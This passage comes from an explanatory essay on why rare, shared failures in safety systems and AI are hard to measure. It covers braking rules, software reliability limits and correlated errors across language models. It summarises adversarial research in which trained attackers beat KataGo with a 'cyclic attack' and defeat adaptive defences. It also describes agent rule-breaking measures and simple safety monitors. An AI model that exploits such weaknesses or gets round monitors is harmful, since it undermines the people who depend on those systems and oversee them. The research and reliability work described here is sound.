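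Regulators can therefore use complaints to identify a problem with a particular model, but not to determine whether false braking became more common after a new standard took effect. To determine that, manufacturers would need to record each automatic braking event, and somebody would have to check a sample of them to see whether there was a real danger.

### The proposal to delay the standard

On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed moving the main deadline from September 2029 to September 2031 and giving small manufacturers until September 2032. The proposal would also clarify how much the speed may vary in the tests and add a way to check that a car detects its own malfunctions. The standard's ban on contact would stay for now.

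In 2024, the agency treated rapid progress in tests as evidence that carmakers could comply by 2029. Two years later, its administrator, Jonathan Morrison, said that the technology "has not progressed as much as expected". In the notice, quoted by Land Line, the agency warned that manufacturers might be unable to certify some vehicles and would then have to stop selling them.

The proposal also asks the public for data on false activations and the dangers of unexpected braking, evidence that the agency said in 2024 it could not find. Comments are due within 60 days of the proposal's publication in the Federal Register. Carmakers that want a weaker standard now have a good reason to publish what they know, but they also have an interest in choosing figures that support their case. The agency could compare their figures with its own tests or ask for the underlying records.

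Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety's *Statement on NHTSA Decision to Extend Compliance Deadline for AEB Rule* (2026) called the change "an unnecessary delay" and opposed any weakening of the rule. The group found it especially strange that the government was speeding up the introduction of self-driving cars, which also rely on automatic braking. By the agency's own estimate, a two-year delay could eventually mean about 720 fewer lives saved. The figure would be lower if many manufacturers met the standard early or existing systems kept improving, and false braking would reduce it further.

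The carmakers welcomed the proposal but wanted changes to the standard as well as extra time. John Bozzella, who heads the Alliance, said that without substantial changes the standard would make cars brake unpredictably and confuse drivers, according to Boursorama. He also said some models might disappear from the market.

The Alliance had already asked the federal appeals court in Washington to review the standard, Harris, Cheatum and Brown (2026) report in *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*. It filed on 17 January 2025, three days before the Trump administration took office. The government then asked the court to pause the case while the government reviewed the rule, and the court agreed on 28 February 2025. The case was still pending in November 2026. Until the agency issues a final rule or the court intervenes, carmakers have to comply by September 2029.

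## Why a better average says little about rare failures

Manufacturers could collect the missing figure in the dispute over automatic braking, because false braking happens often enough to count. A safety system's worst failures are harder to measure because they can be so rare that none occurs in testing or in years of use. Until one does, the system's average is the same as it would be if such failures were impossible.

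### What a record without failures shows

Suppose a system fails with probability *p* on each trial, independently of the other trials. The chance of seeing no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is about 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. A higher failure rate would produce at least one failure more than 95% of the time. When no failures occur, statisticians therefore take 3/*n* as the 95% upper bound on the failure rate, which they call the rule of three.

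The F-16's flight tests included 1,670 automatic recoveries without a failure, so the upper bound on the failure rate is about 0.18%, or one in 560. The true rate may be far lower, but the tests can't show that. Even if Utah's doctors had agreed with all of the AI's first 250 prescription renewals, its error rate could still have been as high as one in 83.

The rule also assumes that the trials resemble real use, so even the 0.18% covers only planned dives in working aircraft.

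The usual target for catastrophic failures of an airliner's systems is at most one per billion flight hours. To show from flight records that a system meets this target, engineers would need about three billion hours without such a failure. A thousand aircraft flying ten hours a day would take more than 800 years to fly that many hours.

### Attempts to avoid the billion-hour test

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA researchers Butler and Finelli examined several ways of avoiding such a test. One was to run a program until it fails, fix the bug, repeat the process, and use a model to predict how reliable the program will become. In one experiment, a program's failure rate dropped from 98% of inputs to 0.08% over six bugs. If that trend continued, testers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach one failure in a billion ten-hour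 flights, and the last bug would take about 340,000 years to appear.

Testing for rare failures can be practical for slow systems. If a system receives one input a day and a computer can test each input in a tenth of a second, the test takes only about 1.3 years. Flight controls process ten or more inputs a second, so they don't gain this advantage. The approach looks more promising for medical AI, which can work through old cases much faster than patients arrive. But a case is useful for testing only if somebody knows the right answer, and many old cases don't meet that condition.

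In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) reached a similar limit by calculating how confident someone who starts with no opinion should be in a system that has not yet failed. If it has run for *t*₀ hours without failing, the chance that it will run for another *t* hours is *t*₀/(*t*₀ + *t*). After 1,000 hours without failing, a system has an even chance of lasting another 1,000, but only about a one-in-a-thousand chance of lasting another million.

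An assessor can start with more confidence, perhaps because the developers have a good record. But under Littlewood and Strigini's formula, developers whose ten previous products all succeeded have a 92% chance of succeeding with the next one, which is far below the confidence a flight control system needs.

Regulators approved such systems anyway, relying on good development practice instead of a measured failure rate. According to *Design for Validation*, Brian Perry, who headed avionics at the British aviation authority, admitted that the authority could not fully verify the A320's software. Butler and Finelli warned that without a major change in methods, disasters were almost certain to become more frequent. The record since then doesn't support that warning for airliners, because fatal loss-of-control accidents are much rarer in fly-by-wire aircraft. But they were right that nobody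 could have demonstrated this in advance.

### How the methods have changed since 1993

In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) revisited their main conclusion after 20 years and found it still valid. Faster computers had made very long simulated tests feasible, so the doubt was now whether the test equipment could reliably tell right outputs from wrong ones. Requirements had also become stricter. The protection system of Britain's Sizewell B reactor was supposed to fail at most once in ten million demands, and that of a proposed newer reactor at most once in a billion.

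They also corrected readers who attributed a fixed limit to them, such as one failure in 10,000. The limit depends on the system and the evidence. In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, Ashmore (2014) likewise argues that engineers can measure software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all.

A newer approach, conservative Bayesian inference, calculates the most pessimistic conclusion that fits the few things an assessor is prepared to assume. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, use it to work out the worst-case chance that software will run without failing in future. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, drop the assumption that tests are independent. They find that a clean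 record can sometimes justify less confidence than a record with a few failures. An unbroken run of successes may mean that the tests kept repeating the same easy situation.

These methods make the reasoning more honest, but they can't supply the missing hours of operation.

### Separate programs with the same mistake

Engineers protect aircraft against hardware failures by installing several units that vote on the correct output. Butler and Finelli considered doing the same with software, using three programs written by separate teams. If each program fails once in a million runs and the failures are independent, two of them fail together about three times in a trillion runs.

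How often the programs fail together depends on whether their failures are independent. Suppose each of two programs fails once in 100,000 hours. If their failures were independent, they would fail together about once in ten billion hours. Suppose instead that a shared misunderstanding makes them fail together once in ten million hours. A test lasting 100 years would still have about a 92% chance of finding no joint failure, and the testers would probably conclude that the programs were independent.

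Knight and Leveson had 27 versions of a program written and ran each on a million inputs. The versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Littlewood and Strigini explain that this can happen even if the teams writing the programs never influence one another, because some inputs are harder than others. If one program fails on an input, that input is probably hard, so the next program is more likely to fail on it too.

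### A machine with a third of the errors

Different people mostly make different mistakes. A tired radiologist may misread a scan that a colleague reads correctly. People do share some mistakes. For decades, doctors advised parents to put babies to sleep on their fronts, which raised the risk of cot death. But copies of one program share all their faults, as the A320 recall showed.

Suppose an AI makes 10,000 decisions a year and gets 1% of them wrong, while people would get 3% wrong. The AI then makes 100 errors a year, 200 fewer than people would. Suppose there is also a 2% chance each year of a shared fault that adds 10,000 errors. On average, the fault adds 200 errors a year, which cancels the gain.

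The chance of ten years without the fault is 0.98¹⁰, or about 82%. So the AI would most likely have ten years of records showing a third of the human error rate, although on average it is no better than people.

A hospital's 100,000 decisions are plenty for estimating the 1%, but for a fault that strikes all copies at once, each year is roughly one trial. Ten years without such a fault can't rule out a yearly chance of 26%. (This figure comes from the exact formula because 3/*n* is too rough when *n* is so small.) Ruling out a chance above 2% would take about 149 such years.

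Using many different systems would help in two ways. If 100 hospitals each used a different AI, and each AI had an independent 2% chance per year of a serious fault, about two would go wrong every year. Each fault would harm only one hospital's patients, and regulators would soon know how common such faults were. This works only if the systems fail independently.

### Go programs that lose to simple tricks

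Computers have been stronger than the best human players of the board game Go since the 2010s. KataGo, a free program released in 2019, is one of the strongest, and many professionals train with it. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) showed that a second program, trained only to find KataGo's weaknesses, could beat it without being good at Go. As far as the researchers knew, nobody had exploited these weaknesses in KataGo's three years of public use.

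In the best-known attack, the cyclic attack, the attacker gets KataGo to form a ring of stones and then surrounds the ring, and KataGo doesn't detect the danger in time. A human expert can copy the trick, and even a beginner can learn to defend against it. The attack also works on at least five other strong Go programs, according to *Adversarial policies in Go*, so programs developed separately ended up with the same weakness.

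Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences by training new attackers against each.

| Defence | Result |
|---|---|
| KataGo's developers added positions from known attacks to its training | A new cyclic attacker won 56% of games against the May 2024 version, even when KataGo searched deeply before each move |
| The researchers alternated attack and defence training for nine rounds | A new attacker won 81% of games at a moderate search depth, using under 5% of the defender's training compute |
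| The researchers built a program on a different kind of neural network | It still lost to cyclic attacks |

The defended programs usually beat the attacks they had trained against but lost to slightly different ones. Tseng and colleagues, who published the study in April 2025, concluded that no defence withstood attackers who adapted to it.

These losses happened only because someone looked for ways to cause them. The fatal positions hardly ever arise in ordinary games, so the results are weak evidence of how often a medical AI would fail by accident. They are stronger evidence about weapons and any system a fraudster might want to fool. They also show that a program can play far better than any person on average and still make mistakes that a person would easily avoid.

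### Do different AI models make the same mistakes?

Buying AI from several companies is a common suggestion for avoiding shared faults. Recent studies give reasons to doubt that it works well.

*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) measured how closely language models' errors match on forecasting questions. For two copies of the same model, the average correlation was 0.68, where 0 means unrelated errors and 1 means identical ones. If errors have a correlation *ρ*, then *N* forecasters are worth about *N*/(1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*) independent ones. Ten copies are therefore worth about 1.4 independent forecasters, and even a million would be worth less than 1.5.

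Copies of one model should be similar, so comparisons between companies matter more. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 forecasting questions and found error correlations of 0.74 to 0.82. These figures probably overstate how similar the models' mistakes are. Some models may have seen some of the answers in training. The measure also subtracts each question's outcome from every model's forecast, which ties the errors together. Two forecasters who always said 50% would have perfectly correlated errors without having made any mistake in common.

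*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) cites better evidence, the finding that models from different providers pick the same wrong answer more often than they would by chance. It concludes that counting providers may overstate how diverse a set of models is.

How often models would agree by chance is debatable. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues that this depends on what a researcher counts as independent, and on which models and questions the comparison includes. Even unrelated models tend to get hard questions wrong. But if a hospital uses a second model to check the first and both miss the same tumour, the check has failed, whatever caused them to agree.

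The harm can also fall repeatedly on the same people. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026), summarising earlier work, describes how a shared scoring rule can look best to each organisation that adopts it yet leave society worse off. It also describes how systems built from the same components tend to reject the same individuals. A patient whose symptoms confuse one such system would likely be misjudged by the others too.

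### Measuring reliability apart from accuracy

Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect people to keep control of AI for decades, have also worked on measuring what an average leaves out. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 as agents, which carry out tasks by using software tools. They defined twelve measures in four groups:

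- consistency, whether the agent gets the same result when it repeats a task
- robustness, whether it copes with rephrased instructions or a failing tool
- predictability, whether its stated confidence matches its results
- safety, how often it breaks rules and how much harm follows

Accuracy isn't enough because it doesn't measure how predictably an agent fails. If an agent succeeds at a task with frequency *p*, its consistency score on that task is (2*p* − 1)². An agent that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, and one that succeeds half the time scores 0. Suppose one agent always succeeds on the same half of the tasks, and another succeeds half the time on every task. Both are 50% accurate, but people can plan around the first by giving it only the tasks it can do, while they can't tell when the second will fail.

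Over 24 months of agent releases, accuracy rose much more than overall reliability. Reliability improved moderately in simulated customer service and hardly at all in general research tasks. The agents' stated confidence became more realistic on average, but on the research tasks it did not get better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. A hospital would need that ability to send only doubtful cases to a doctor. Agents also coped better with broken tools than with reworded instructions.

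Rabanser and colleagues left safety out of their overall score because an average would hide an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1%. They suggest an agent that succeeds at 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably at the rest could be a useful assistant but not an acceptable autonomous system.

The study is too small to measure rare failures. The customer service test had 26 tasks, each run five times, so an agent that never broke a rule in those 130 runs could still break one as often as about once in 43 runs. The rate could be even higher, because repeated runs of one task aren't independent. Another language model checked for violations and may have missed some.

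### Searching for failures too rare to sample

A failure that happens once in ten million requests probably won't appear in a test of 10,000, but it will happen about ten times a day in a system that receives 100 million requests daily. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) describes this gap between small tests and mass use, and *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) warns that failures nobody saw during development are likely to become prominent afterwards.

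Researchers can estimate some of these rates without billions of trials by splitting the path to a failure into stages. Suppose one answer in 1,000 drifts towards dangerous advice, one in 1,000 of those drifts further, and one in 1,000 of those becomes lethal. The overall rate is then one in a billion. A few thousand runs restarted from each stage are enough to estimate the three fractions, which researchers then multiply.

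*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) takes a similar approach, using the model's internal activity to repeatedly shift computing effort towards half-finished answers that seem likely to end in the failure. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) targets probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, and finds that some estimation methods overestimate the probability of rare failures.

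These methods weaken the claim that nobody can measure very low failure rates, and flight control engineers had nothing like them in 1993. But researchers must specify in advance which failure they are looking for, and the estimate holds only for the kind of requests they assumed. Nobody at Airbus would have searched for two false spikes 1.2 seconds apart unless they already suspected the fault behind the Qantas dive.

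### The cost of waiting for proof

Supporters of AI can reply that people aren't held to this standard. Nobody has shown that doctors are free of rare, shared mistakes, and human failures are also poorly measured. The radiologists in the Danish X-ray study missed many abnormalities, which routine hospital statistics would probably not have shown.

Waiting for proof also leads to deaths. In the example above, each year without the AI means 200 more errors, so waiting 149 years would mean nearly 30,000. Littlewood and Strigini were sceptical about proving extreme reliability, but in 1993 they accepted a version of this argument for surgery, writing that because surgeons fail fairly often, "a moderately dependable robot would often reduce the current level of risk".

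Human errors are poorly measured too. That is a good answer to anyone who demands a failure rate of one in a billion from a system that replaces people who fail three times in a hundred, since a trial with a few thousand cases can show that 1% is better than 3%. It is a weaker answer to the worry that a fault shared by every copy of a system can cause failures everywhere at once, because human errors don't happen that way, however poorly they are measured.

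The example also suggests a way to use the AI without waiting for proof. If the hospital detects the fault and stops the AI after a month instead of a year, the fault adds about 830 errors instead of 10,000. If the fault has a 2% chance of occurring each year, that averages about 17 extra errors a year, which leaves most of the gain of 200. The hospital doesn't need to know whether the chance is 2%, because even at 10% the average loss would be about 83 a year, still less than the gain.

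### Ways to limit a shared fault

One way to guard against rare failures is to add a simple monitor that watches for a single dangerous outcome and blocks it. Littlewood and Strigini recommended making such monitors as independent of the main system as possible. Under British nuclear guidelines at the time, designers could not assume that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands, so they had to add separate protection.

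Multiplying the failure rates of two complex systems doesn't show how often both fail together, because the same hard input can defeat both. With a monitor simple enough that it may have no faults, engineers can instead multiply the main system's failure rate by the chance that the monitor has any fault. If the main system fails once in 10,000 demands and that chance is one in 100, the two fail together at most about once in a million demands. This works only for dangers that engineers can define exactly, so a simple monitor can't catch a wrong diagnosis, which they can't define that way. The monitor can also fail with the main system if both use the same sensors, or if the engineers misunderstood the danger when they specified the monitor.

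A staged release puts few people at risk while little is known about the system. For self-driving cars, Bishop and colleagues tied each expansion to a cautious estimate of the chance that the next period will pass without a failure, a method that *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) calls confidence bootstrapping. By Littlewood and Strigini's formula, a fleet that has driven a million kilometres without a serious failure has about a 91% chance of driving the next 100,000 safely. But a small fleet in one sunny city won't reveal a fault that appears only in snow, and after each software update it is unclear how much of the earlier record still applies.

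When one operator reports a near miss, the report can protect others, as JetBlue's did for other A320 operators. Rabanser and colleagues recommend similar reporting and investigation for AI agents. But people can report only what they recognise as a failure. Much false braking is never reported, and a patient who is wrongly reassured and dies two years later may never appear in a report either.

Sampled review can find errors that nobody reports. If doctors check 5% of the 10,000 decisions made each year, they see about 42 a month and would normally find an error every two or three months. If a new fault makes a tenth of all decisions wrong, they will find about four errors a month, enough to raise the alarm quickly. But a fault that harms one patient in 1,000 harms ten a year, and the sample will include one about every two years. As in the Utah pilot, reviewers who see only the information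 the AI gathered will also miss anything it left out.

Finally, people need to be able to take over. The Polish colonoscopy study suggests that doctors may lose skill when they work with AI, so a hospital could have doctors handle 5% of cases without it. At the error rates in the example, those 500 cases would contain about ten more errors a year than if the AI had decided them, but the doctors would stay in practice. The hospital would also need more doctors than those 500 cases require, so that they could take over the other 9,500 if it had to switch the AI off.
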